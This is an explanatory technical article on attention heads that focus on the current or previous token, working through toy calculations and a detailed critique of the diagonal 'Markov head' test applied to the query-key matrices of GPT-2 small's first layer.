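# Attention heads that focus on the most recent token: how they are detected and what they show about transformers

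## What does it mean for an attention head to focus on the most recent token?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Attention heads carry information from one place in the sequence to another. For each item, a head computes a weighted average of information from that item and earlier ones. Some heads spread the weight over a whole paragraph, and others concentrate it on one word. A few put almost all of it on the item being processed, so the average contains little information from earlier items.

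In *Enhancing Cross-domain Pre-Trained Decision Transformers with Adaptive Attention* (2024), Zhao, Xu and colleagues attributed this behaviour to three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and named them "Markov heads". They published a version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 as *Unveiling Markov heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to know why a network trained on English text makes a good starting point for one that controls simulated robots, and their explanation was these heads. They identified the heads from the trained weights alone, without measuring attention on any text.

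### From tokens to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, it looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is 768 in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). The sum is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because the vector for one token often comes to hold information about other tokens.

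GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Each head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn a token's residual vector x_i into shorter vectors of k numbers (k is 64 here): a query x_i W_Q, a key x_i W_K and a value x_i W_V. The head compares the query of one token with the key of another by taking their dot product, that is, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The score that token i gives to token j is

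s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √k = x_i A x_jᵀ / √k, where A = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Dividing by √k stops the scores from growing with head width. The query and key weights affect the score only through their product, the d × d query-key matrix A, so A contains everything they contribute to where the head attends. The value weights and the fourth matrix, W_O, likewise combine into the output-value matrix W_V W_O, which determines what the head writes once it has attended.

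*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this row-vector form. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their query-key matrix is W_QᵀW_K. Both versions leave out bias terms, which GPT-2 has. Also, x_i in GPT-2 is the residual vector after layer normalization has centred and rescaled it.

Two steps turn scores into weights. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it must not have access to later ones. The causal mask therefore removes every score with j greater than i. The softmax function then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by the total for its row:

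p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(s_im).

The resulting table of weights, with one row for each attending token, is the attention pattern.

A toy head with d = 2 and k = 2 shows the calculation. Let the text be "the cat sat", with vectors x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (1, 1), and let A have the rows (3, 1) and (0, 3). For "sat", x_3 A is (3, 4), and its dot products with the three token vectors are 3, 4 and 7. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 2.12, 2.83 and 4.95, whose exponentials are 8.3, 16.9 and 141.1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 166.4, gives weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. For "cat", x_2 A is (0, 3), its dot products with the first two token vectors are 0 and 3, and the weights are 0.11 and 0.89. "The" can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1.

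| Attending token | weight on "the" | weight on "cat" | weight on "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Without the mask, "the" would put 62% of its weight on "sat", because x_1 A x_3ᵀ is 4 while x_1 A x_1ᵀ is 3.

For "sat", the weighted average of the three vectors is (0.90, 0.95), close to its own vector (1, 1). The head multiplies this average by its output-value matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "sat". Elhage and colleagues stress that which token a head reads is separable from what it reads there and how it writes it. Focus on a particular token therefore depends only on the scores, and two heads with the pattern above could write entirely different things.

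### The current token and the previous token

In the toy example, the weight lies mainly on the diagonal of the pattern, where each token attends to itself. A head that does this on real text is a current-token head. But "most recent" can also mean the token just before the current one. When the model has just received "sat" and is about to predict what follows, "sat" is the newest token in its input, but "cat" is the most recent token before "sat". A head that attends one position back is a previous-token head, and it puts its weight on the line just below the diagonal.

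Both patterns appear in trained models. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, trained transformers to translate between English, French and German. They drew heatmaps of all 96 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, for ten sentences in each language pair. In some heads, especially in the first layer, each position attended to itself. Others showed a "parallel diagonal", with each position attending to the one before or the one after, which is possible because an encoder has no causal mask. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, call a head that attends one token back a "shifting" head.

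The distinction between current-token and previous-token heads is not always sharp. Elhage and colleagues found a head in a one-layer model that attends either to the current token or to the previous one. In a two-layer model, they found another that attends mainly to the previous token but also, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two back. There is no fixed threshold for how much attention must fall on one diagonal of the attention pattern before a head gets either label, so the cutoff is a matter of convention.

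Zhao and colleagues use "last-input token" to mean the current token. The ICML abstract's phrase "extreme attention on the last-input token" is ambiguous, but their mathematics makes the meaning clear, because it compares the score of a token's vector with itself against its score with another token's vector. Their application supports the same reading. They study the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a repeating sequence of desired return, state and action. The model chooses the action at time t using its output at the current state s_t, the last token in the input, so attending to the last-input token means attending to the current state. A previous-token head at the same point would attend to the desired return, which comes immediately before the state. The previous state is three tokens back. Confusing the two senses of "most recent" would therefore turn a claim about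 states into a claim about returns.

In every causal head, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1, as Viganò and colleagues note. The first entry on the diagonal therefore carries no information about the head.

### Two matrices, each with a diagonal

The query-key matrix and the attention pattern are both square, and "the diagonal" can refer to either. They have little else in common.

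The rows and columns of A stand for coordinates of the residual vector. A is 2 × 2 in the toy example and 768 × 768 in GPT-2 small, however long the text. Once training ends it does not change. Written out in full,

x_i A x_jᵀ = Σ_a Σ_b x_ia A_ab x_jb,

so the entry A_ab multiplies coordinate a of the attending token by coordinate b of the attended one. A diagonal entry A_aa pairs a coordinate with the same coordinate. It says nothing about whether the two tokens sit in the same place.

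The attention pattern has a row and a column for each token, so it is 3 × 3 in the example and T × T for a text of T tokens. The head computes a new pattern for every input. The diagonal entry p_ii is the weight that token i puts on itself.

A current-token head is defined by the diagonal of its attention pattern, whereas Zhao and colleagues' test looks for large positive entries on the diagonal of A. The two are related, but not by definition. When a token is scored against itself, each diagonal entry of A multiplies a square, x_ia², which cannot be negative, so positive diagonal entries raise the self-score. In the example, they contribute 6 of the 7 points that "sat" scores with itself. But the weight on the pattern's diagonal also depends on the token vectors and the scores of the competing tokens, which A does not contain.

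A further difficulty is that the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting layer normalization aside, the residual stream has no "privileged basis". One could rotate its axes, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Turning the axes of the toy example by 45 degrees changes the diagonal of A from (3, 3) to (3.5, 2.5), but every score and attention weight stays the same. The attention pattern avoids this problem because its rows and columns are the tokens of the text, which can't be rotated without changing the input.

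The notation makes these matrices easy to confuse. Elhage and colleagues and Viganò and colleagues use A for the attention pattern, but Zhao and colleagues use it for the query-key matrix. In proving a theorem about random token vectors, Zhao and colleagues also use A for a table of expected scores between tokens. They call both the query-key matrix and this table Markov matrices, although the matrix is indexed by coordinates and the table by positions.

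### What "Markov" refers to

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. Its transition matrix, or Markov matrix, lists these probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j, so no entry is negative and every row sums to 1.

Any attention pattern can be read as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, because softmax makes the weights non-negative and each row sum to 1. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats tokens as states and attention weights as transition probabilities, then follows the chain for several steps to trace attention that passes through intermediate tokens, mostly in image models. In this interpretation, a head that attends only to the current token is a chain that never leaves its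 starting state.

A query-key matrix need not be a transition matrix. The rows of the toy A sum to 4 and 3 rather than 1, and nothing in training forces the entries of such a matrix to be positive. Zhao and colleagues use "Markov matrix" to mean, roughly, a matrix whose diagonal entries are all positive and much larger than the rest. A matrix can meet either definition without meeting the other. A 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all 1/3 is a transition matrix, but its diagonal does not stand out. A 3 × 3 matrix with 5 on the diagonal and −0.1 everywhere else meets Zhao and colleagues' definition, but it is not a transition matrix because probabilities cannot be negative.

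"Transition matrix" is also used more loosely. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the term to the query-key and output-value matrices after they are multiplied out to have a row and a column for every token type in the vocabulary. These matrices contain scores and effects on predictions, not probabilities. They also have a diagonal, but each entry on it pairs a token type with itself, regardless of where it occurs in the text.

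The name "Markov head" comes from the idea of memorylessness. Zhao and colleagues study control problems of a kind usually modelled as Markov decision processes, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that can observe the full state therefore loses nothing by ignoring the past. Zhao and colleagues link their heads to older work on memoryless policies, which choose an action from the present observation alone. A head that reads only the current state does something similar inside the network.

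The analogy is closest in the first layer, which contains the three heads, because the current token's vector there holds only that token's embedding and position. It fails in later layers, where the vector also includes information that earlier layers added from other tokens. Mareček and Rosa made the same point about attention heatmaps in general, warning that attending to a word's position does not mean retrieving that word alone. Even when the analogy holds for one head, the model has many others that can attend to earlier tokens, so a transformer with Markov heads is not itself a memoryless policy.

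Separate research, including *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), trains or constructs transformers for sequences generated by Markov chains. There, "Markov" describes the data, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. Researchers study how many layers and heads a model needs to estimate those probabilities from its input sequence.

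## How does the diagonal test on a head's weights work?

Zhao and colleagues test a head by checking whether the entries of its query-key matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, meet two conditions. In their 2025 version, a matrix that meets both conditions is a Markov matrix (Definition 4.1), and a head with such a query-key matrix is a Markov head (Definition 4.2).

### The two conditions

The first condition is that every diagonal entry is positive: A_aa > 0 for each of the d coordinates. The second sets a minimum for the diagonal ratio, which is the average size of the diagonal entries divided by the average size of all the others, ignoring signs:

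[ (1/d) Σ_a |A_aa| ] / [ (1/(d² − d)) Σ_{a≠b} |A_ab| ] > r.

The threshold r is a large positive number that whoever runs the test has to choose.

For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (5, 0.3, −0.2), (0.1, 6, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.2, 7) has diagonal entries that are all positive and average 6. The absolute values of the six other entries add up to 1.5, so they average 0.25. The ratio is 6/0.25 = 24, so the matrix passes with r = 20.

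If the 5 becomes −5, the ratio is still 24. But the matrix fails the test because one diagonal entry is now negative, which lowers the score a token gives itself.

A head can also fail the test on the ratio alone and still attend mostly to the current token. The toy head in the previous section had a query-key matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 3). Its diagonal entries average 3 and the others 0.5, so its ratio is only 6. Yet "cat" and "sat" put 89% and 85% of their attention on themselves.

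The sign condition is strict, since one slightly negative entry among 768 disqualifies a head. The ratio is less strict because it is an average. If the diagonal of the passing matrix were 0.01, 0.01 and 17.98, the ratio would still be 24, even though two diagonal entries would be smaller than every off-diagonal entry.

Multiplying the matrix by a positive constant changes neither result. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how large the head's scores are, although softmax is very sensitive to their size.

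The test also leaves out the gains in GPT-2's layer normalization, which multiplies each coordinate a by a learned gain g_a before the vector reaches the head. Including the gains would turn A_ab into g_a A_ab g_b. Each diagonal entry would be multiplied by g_a², so it would keep its sign unless the gain was zero, but the ratio could go up or down.

### What random weights would score

Random matrices help show how demanding the test is. If W_Q and W_K contain independent random numbers centred on zero, the diagonal entries of A are about the same size as the others, so the ratio is close to 1. Each diagonal entry has an even chance of being positive, and the chance that all 768 are positive is 1 in 2^768.

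When W_Q and W_K are the same random matrix, every diagonal entry of A is a sum of squares, so the sign condition holds. If its random entries come from a normal distribution, the ratio is about √(πk/2), which is about 10 for a head width of k = 64. The ratio does not depend on the model width d.

Trockman and Kolter (2023) considered this construction in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* while designing starting weights for vision transformers, which process images. They pointed out that rescaling the random matrix doesn't change the ratio between the diagonal and the surrounding noise. To control that ratio, they instead built A as a random matrix plus a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

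The idea came from trained models. In many heads of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, the diagonal of W_Q W_Kᵀ was noticeably positive. The pattern was less clear in language models, where the diagonal was often negative.

A head whose only special feature is matching query and key weights would therefore pass a threshold of r = 8 but not one of r = 20.

### Ordinary diagonal dominance is much stricter

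Mathematicians call a matrix strictly diagonally dominant if, in every row, the diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than all the other entries in that row put together:

|A_aa| > Σ_{b≠a} |A_ab| for every a.

Zhao and colleagues' test compares the diagonal with the average of the other entries, while diagonal dominance compares it with their sum. The difference is slight in a small matrix. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 3) is diagonally dominant, since 3 exceeds 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, but its ratio is too low to meet either threshold.

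A large matrix can pass the test even when the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to much more than the diagonal entry. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix with 25 in every diagonal position and 1 everywhere else has a ratio of 25, so it passes with r = 20. But the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to 767, about 31 times the diagonal entry.

Summing the dominance condition over all rows shows that a strictly dominant matrix must have a diagonal ratio above d − 1, which is 767 for GPT-2 small. The highest ratio Zhao and colleagues report is 29.67, at which the off-diagonal entries in an average row add up to about 26 times the average diagonal entry.

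No head in GPT-2 small can have a strictly diagonally dominant query-key matrix. A strictly diagonally dominant matrix is always invertible, so a 768 × 768 one has rank 768. The query-key matrix A is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64.

Some researchers use the term more loosely. *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) describes many query-key matrices in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as "diagonally dominated". BERT's base version has the same width and head width as GPT-2 small, so the rank argument applies to it too. The paper's evidence is heatmaps of absolute values for heads in four layers, each cropped to the top-left 32 × 32 block. A bright diagonal in these heatmaps means that diagonal entries are larger than typical nearby entries, which is closer to what the diagonal ratio measures.

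### The twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer

Zhao and colleagues reported the ratios for all 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small in the September 2024 version of their paper. They suggested r = 20 in a footnote, without deriving it. The last two columns below show the results of applying both conditions with that threshold and with the r = 8 of the 2025 version.

| Head | All diagonal entries positive? | Diagonal ratio | Passes with r = 20? | Passes with r = 8? |
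|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H0 | no | 3.91 | no | no |
| L0H1 | yes | 23.61 | yes | yes |
| L0H2 | no | 3.36 | no | no |
| L0H3 | yes | 7.63 | no | no |
| L0H4 | yes | 6.54 | no | no |
| L0H5 | yes | 29.67 | yes | yes |
| L0H6 | no | 1.87 | no | no |
| L0H7 | no | 2.41 | no | no |
| L0H8 | no | 3.25 | no | no |
| L0H9 | no | 15.37 | no | no |
| L0H10 | yes | 23.7 | yes | yes |
| L0H11 | no | 1.39 | no | no |

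Heads 1, 5 and 10 pass with either threshold. Five heads have an all-positive diagonal. Two of them have ratios of 6.54 and 7.63, and the other three have ratios of 23.61, 23.7 and 29.67. In this layer, any r from 7.63 up to just below 23.61 selects the same three heads. But the table covers only 12 of the model's 144 heads, and the same threshold could separate heads with similar ratios in another layer.

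Head 9's ratio is twice that of head 3, but at least one of its diagonal entries is negative, and the table does not show how many. If only a few are negative, head 9 is nearly a Markov head, but if most are, its diagonal tends to lower a token's attention score for itself, which is the opposite behaviour. The ratio can't distinguish these cases because it ignores signs.

The 2025 version replaces the ratios with ticks and crosses, and it marks head 9 as failing the ratio condition. That is inconsistent with the earlier ratio of 15.37, which is almost twice the threshold of r = 8. The cross would be correct for r = 20, so Zhao and colleagues may have kept the old marks when they lowered the threshold, or they may have recalculated the ratios. Head 9 fails the sign condition either way, so the list of Markov heads is unaffected.

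### Where the threshold comes from

In the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues justify their threshold with the inequality r > ln(d − 1) + 1. The argument applies softmax to the entries of the query-key matrix. It is easiest to follow for a row with one diagonal entry D and d − 1 other entries, all equal to O. Softmax gives the diagonal entry the weight

e^D / (e^D + (d − 1)e^O).

This is more than half when e^D > (d − 1)e^O, or D − O > ln(d − 1). The ratio of the two entries is r = D/O, so one can write D as rO and rearrange:

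r > 1 + ln(d − 1)/O.

Setting O = 1 gives the published inequality, and no other value of O does.

Zhao and colleagues put the average absolute value of the off-diagonal entries on the order of 0.01, far below 1. With O = 0.01, the ratio would have to exceed 665 for d = 768 and 415 for d = 64. No head in the table comes close to either value. Head 5 would have a diagonal entry of about 0.30, and softmax over a row of 768 entries would give that entry a weight of 0.0017, barely more than the 0.0013 each entry would get if all were equal.

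No threshold on the ratio alone can guarantee a particular softmax weight, whatever the choice of O, because the ratio is the same for A and 100A, while softmax turns them into very different weights. The derivation also treats each entry as equal to the average absolute value, although real off-diagonal entries can be negative.

More fundamentally, attention heads apply softmax to the scores of tokens, not to a row of A, whose entries correspond to coordinates. If the other T − 1 tokens all have the same score, the current token gets more than half the attention when its score exceeds theirs by more than ln(T − 1). This margin depends on the length of the text, not the width of the model, and is 6.93 at GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens. The inequality for r therefore gives no reason to expect a head with a ratio above 8 to attend to the current token.

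The value of d that Zhao and colleagues use in their formula is a further problem. They use d = 64, which gives a minimum r of 5.14. Heads 3 and 4 have all-positive diagonals and ratios of 7.63 and 6.54, so they would pass if r were set to that minimum. With d = 768, the minimum is 7.64, which excludes head 3 by about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues chose r = 8, which satisfies both versions of the inequality and excludes both heads. Although 8 is the next whole number above 7.64, they do not derive it from d = 768.

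The threshold is best understood as a convention for separating the high-scoring heads from the rest. The gap between the two groups' scores in the table supports it better than the formula does.

### 768 by 768 or 64 by 64?

The value d = 64 raises the question of which matrix Zhao and colleagues tested. In GPT-2 small, 64 is the width of a head, not of the model. W_Q and W_K are both 768 × 64, and there are two ways to multiply them:

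- W_Q W_Kᵀ is 768 × 768. This is the query-key matrix A.
- W_QᵀW_K is 64 × 64.

Only the 768 × 768 product can produce an attention score from token vectors, which have 768 entries each. The 64 × 64 product has a row for each query feature and a column for each key feature, and each entry measures how much the weights behind those two features overlap. A head computes an attention score from the dot product of a query and a key, without ever using the 64 × 64 product.

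That smaller matrix is also not fixed by the head's behaviour. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) includes a proof that one can replace W_Q with W_Q D and W_K with W_K(Dᵀ)⁻¹, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix D, without changing the head's output. The two changes cancel in the larger product:

(W_Q D)(W_K(Dᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q D D⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The factors of D do not cancel in W_QᵀW_K. For a head of width 2, suppose that this product has 3 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it fails the sign condition. If D rotates the head's two internal axes by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries become 1 and the other two entries become 2 in absolute value. The diagonal is now all positive, with a ratio of 0.5, even though every attention weight is the same as before.

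The diagonal of A also depends on the choice of axes, but changing the axes means adjusting the whole model. An adjustment inside a single head can change the 64 × 64 product, so that product's diagonal is even less informative about what the head does.

The size of the matrix product also affects how to judge the reported ratios. If W_Q and W_K were the same random matrix, the ratio would be about 10 for the 768 × 768 product and about 35 for the 64 × 64 product. A ratio of 29.67 is therefore far above this baseline for the larger matrix and somewhat below it for the smaller one.

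Such a high ratio also implies that the entries of the 768 × 768 matrix are uneven. A matrix A of rank k satisfies (Σ_a A_aa)² ≤ k Σ_{a,b} A_ab². If all the diagonal entries were equal, they could be at most 8.35 times the root-mean-square size of the off-diagonal entries. Ratios between 23 and 30 are possible only if a few off-diagonal entries are much larger than the rest, or if the diagonal itself is very uneven. If the diagonal is uneven, a small number of coordinates could account for most of a head's diagonal average.

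Most of the evidence in the paper suggests that Zhao and colleagues tested the larger matrix. They define A as a d × d matrix equal to W_Q W_Kᵀ, and they multiply it by token vectors of length d in their attention formula and in their theorem about random vectors. This works only with d = 768. They also describe d_k, the number under the square root in the attention formula, as the embedding dimension, but in GPT-2 d_k is the head width, 64, and the embedding has 768 dimensions. A mix-up between these two widths would explain "d = 64" without any error in the matrix they tested.

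Other researchers who examined the same product used the larger size. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, computed W_Q W_Kᵀ/√k for 12 heads in layer 6 of GPT-2 and stated that it is a d × d matrix. They plotted its diagonal separately from its other entries and published their code. *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* also multiplies BERT's 768 × 64 query and key matrices in the order that gives a 768 × 768 result.

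A programming error could still have produced the smaller matrix. Some software libraries store weight matrices transposed, as 64 × 768, and code that multiplies the first matrix by the transpose of the second would then return a 64 × 64 product. Released code would show whether this happened, but neither the proceedings page nor the preprint listing for *Unveiling Markov heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* links to any.

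Zhao and colleagues built on an earlier method for adapting GPT-2 to control tasks, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) described in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and released code for. The code's documentation covers data and training but does not mention a test on query-key matrices. However, GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone can calculate both products for head 5 and see which has a ratio of 29.67.

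## Does a strong diagonal guarantee attention to the current token?

A strong diagonal does not guarantee attention to the current token. Under the assumptions Zhao and colleagues make, a positive diagonal raises the average score between a token and itself. But attention depends on how that score compares with the scores for the other tokens, and the diagonal ratio does not measure how large those scores are or how widely they vary. Zhao and colleagues support their test with a theorem about average scores (Theorem 4.3) and a corollary about individual sequences (Corollary 4.4). The theorem is correct, but it holds for any query-key matrix whose diagonal entries have a positive sum. The corollary's proof relies on an inequality that the theorem does not prove and that no head in GPT-2 small could satisfy at r = 20.

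### What Theorem 4.3 proves

GPT2-DT, the decision transformer that Zhao and colleagues built from GPT-2, keeps the pretrained attention weights but has a new, randomly initialized embedding layer. Theorem 4.3 therefore treats the token vectors as random, with each coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution. The proof uses mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem states that if A is a Markov matrix, then so is the matrix of expected scores, which has a row and a column for each token.

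The proof starts from the score as a double sum, Σ_a Σ_b A_ab x_ia x_jb, without the division by √k. The expected score is the same sum with each product x_ia x_jb replaced by its average. If i and j are different tokens, the two factors are independent and each averages 0, so every term vanishes. If i and j are the same token, the terms with a ≠ b vanish for the same reason. The terms with a = b contain squares, x_ia², which average 1. This leaves

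E[x_i A x_iᵀ] = A_11 + A_22 + … + A_dd = tr(A),

the trace of A. The table of expected scores therefore has tr(A) in every diagonal position and 0 everywhere else.

The argument needs only a positive trace, not the ratio condition. An all-positive diagonal ensures a positive trace, but so does a diagonal of 10, −1 and −1. A 768 × 768 matrix with 0.01 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else has a diagonal ratio of 0.01, yet its expected scores are 7.68 for a token with itself and 0 for any other pair. The table of expected scores passes the test for every r because its off-diagonal average is zero. (Zhao and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The theorem's conclusion is the same for a ratio of 0.01 as for a ratio of 30, so it gives no reason to prefer heads with a high ratio.

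Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a ratio is also the wrong way to compare them. Suppose the coordinates had mean m instead of 0. Every expected score, including a token's score with itself, would shift by m² times the sum of the entries of A. The shift could bring the ratio between a token's expected score with itself and its expected score with another token close to 1. The difference between the two would still be tr(A), so the attention weights would not reflect the change in the ratio.

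### How much the scores vary

An expected score of zero does not mean that every score is near zero. In a long text, some other token may match the current one by chance, and softmax rewards the highest scores. The theorem leaves out this variation, but one can calculate it under the same assumptions. When one squares the score between two different tokens and averages, only the squared terms survive:

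Var(x_i A x_jᵀ) = Σ_a Σ_b A_ab² = ‖A‖_F².

The standard deviation is ‖A‖_F, the Frobenius norm of A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The natural measure of how far a token's score with itself stands out is therefore a signal-to-noise ratio,

tr(A) / ‖A‖_F.

It gives the average advantage of the current token in standard deviations. Among 59 competing tokens, the highest score is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and among 1,023 it is about 3.2. A current-token head needs an average advantage well above these values, because a token's score with itself also varies, with a standard deviation of up to 1.4 times ‖A‖_F.

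A head's narrow width limits its signal-to-noise ratio. The trace of a matrix is at most the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A matrix of rank k has at most k nonzero singular values, and their sum is at most √k times the Frobenius norm. Heads in GPT-2 small are 64 dimensions wide, so A has rank at most 64 and the ratio cannot exceed 8. A head reaches 8 only if A is a positive multiple of an orthogonal projection onto 64 dimensions. Such a head compares tokens by their dot product in those 64 dimensions and ignores the other 704.

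A signal-to-noise ratio capped at 8 leaves plenty of room for a head to pick out the current token. But the cap means that L0H5's diagonal ratio of 29.67 is at least 3.7 times its signal-to-noise ratio. When every diagonal entry is positive, the diagonal ratio can fall only slightly below the signal-to-noise ratio, so a strong signal implies a high diagonal ratio. A high diagonal ratio does not imply a strong signal, because the ratio averages the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, while the noise depends on their squares. A few very large entries can therefore dominate the noise while barely changing the average.

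A 768 × 768 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, 20,000 in row 1, column 2, and 0s everywhere else has a diagonal ratio of 29.5, so it passes at r = 20. Its trace is 768 and its Frobenius norm is about 20,000, so its signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.04. The large entry multiplies the attending token's first coordinate by the attended token's second coordinate. The head therefore attends to the token with the highest second coordinate when the attending token's first coordinate is positive, and the lowest when it is negative. It picks the current token only slightly more often than chance.

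No GPT-2 head could have this exact matrix, because the matrix has rank 768 and a head is limited to rank 64. But the same construction works at rank 64. A projection onto 63 dimensions can be written in coordinates where its diagonal ratio is 40. Adding 1,000 to one off-diagonal entry then gives a matrix with a diagonal ratio of about 22 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.06.

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, used a closely related measure to study when attention concentrates on a few tokens. For symmetric query-key matrices, the measure is tr(W)/√tr(W²), where W is the query-key matrix multiplied by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this is the trace divided by the Frobenius norm. They gave its upper limit as √d, where d is the model's width, but the limit falls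 to √k when the head's width k is smaller than d.

### The gap in Corollary 4.4

Corollary 4.4 is meant to extend the result from averages over random vectors to individual sequences. For one sequence, let D be the mean absolute score between each token and itself, and let O be the mean absolute score between different tokens. According to the corollary, D/O exceeds r with high probability. Its proof starts with the claim that E[D]/E[O] > r, for which it cites Theorem 4.3.

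The theorem does not show this, because it shows only that the average score between different tokens is zero, whereas O averages absolute values. A score that is equally likely to be 5 or −5 has an average of 0 but an average absolute value of 5. If the scores are roughly normal, E[O] is about 0.8‖A‖_F. When the signal is strong, E[D]/E[O] is then about 1.25 times the signal-to-noise ratio.

The rank limit therefore also caps E[D]/E[O]. For a projection onto 64 dimensions, E[D] is 64 and E[O] is 6.36, which gives a ratio of 10.07. No matrix of rank 64 can have a higher one, whatever its diagonal ratio. At r = 20, the corollary's assumption is false for every head in GPT-2 small. At r = 8, it can hold only for a head whose signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.4 or more out of a possible 8. The matrix with the single entry of 20,000 has an E[D]/E[O] of about 1, despite its diagonal ratio of 29.5.

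The proof's wording, that the inequality holds "for some r > 0", partly hides the problem. Such an r always exists, because any positive number below E[D]/E[O] works. But the definition of a Markov matrix uses a fixed threshold r, and the proof does not show that the inequality holds for that value.

The proof later makes a smaller error by treating all K(K − 1) scores between different tokens as independent, where K is the number of tokens. Scores that share a token are dependent, because an unusually long token vector tends to make all of that token's scores large. The random variation in O therefore shrinks like 1/√K, not 1/K as the stated bound implies. Replacing K(K − 1) with a multiple of K would probably repair this step, but it would not supply the missing inequality. A sound version of the corollary would put its condition on the trace and the Frobenius norm instead of the diagonal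 ratio.

### The same ratio at every scale

The signal-to-noise ratio, like the diagonal ratio, does not measure the size of the scores, so even a perfect ratio does not show how much attention the current token gets.

Let A be c times a projection onto a random 64-dimensional subspace of the 768 dimensions. The diagonal entries average 64/768 = 0.083 times c. The off-diagonal entries average about 0.008 times c in absolute value, so the diagonal ratio is about 10.5 for any c. After division by √k = 8, a token's score with itself averages 8c, and its scores with other tokens average 0 with a standard deviation of about c. The exponential of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation c averages e^(c²/2). A token whose score with itself is average therefore gives itself a weight of about

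e^(8c) / (e^(8c) + (T − 1)e^(c²/2)).

The table shows the result for 60 tokens (20 time steps of return, state and action in a decision transformer) and for 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum.

| c | Diagonal ratio | Weight on the current token, T = 60 | Weight on the current token, T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 11% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 97% | 64% |
| 2 | 10.5 | more than 99.9% | 99.9% |

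All four heads pass the test at r = 8. With 60 tokens, the first spreads nearly nine tenths of its attention over the rest of the sequence, while the last puts almost none there. These figures are for an average token. At c = 1 and T = 60, variation between tokens lowers the mean weight to about 94%. Sequence length matters as well as scale, so the head with c = 1 is less clearly a current-token head at GPT-2's full length than on a short sequence.

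The published numbers allow a rough estimate for L0H5. Its average diagonal entry of about 0.30 implies a trace of about 228. With standard normal inputs, a token's score with itself would then average 28.5 after division by 8, which is very large. If the head's signal-to-noise ratio is near the maximum of 8, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.6, and the current token gets nearly all the attention. If the ratio is 2, the standard deviation is about 14, and the best of 59 competitors would usually score higher than the current token. The Frobenius norm would distinguish these cases, which the diagonal ratio does not.

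But this estimate leaves out the gains in GPT-2's layer normalization. If every gain were 0.2, all the scores would shrink by a factor of 25, while the diagonal ratio would still be 29.67. L0H5's average score for a token with itself would fall from 28.5 to 1.1, and in a sequence of 60 tokens the current token would get about 5% of the attention.

### The ratio depends on the coordinates

Rotating the axes of the residual stream replaces every token vector x with xR and the query-key matrix A with RᵀAR, where R is a rotation matrix. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix, the rotations cancel:

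(x_i R)(RᵀAR)(x_j R)ᵀ = x_i A x_jᵀ.

*SliceGPT* (2024), which describes a method for shrinking language models, applies the same invariance to whole networks. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) includes a proof that attention scores stay the same even when the queries and keys have bias terms.

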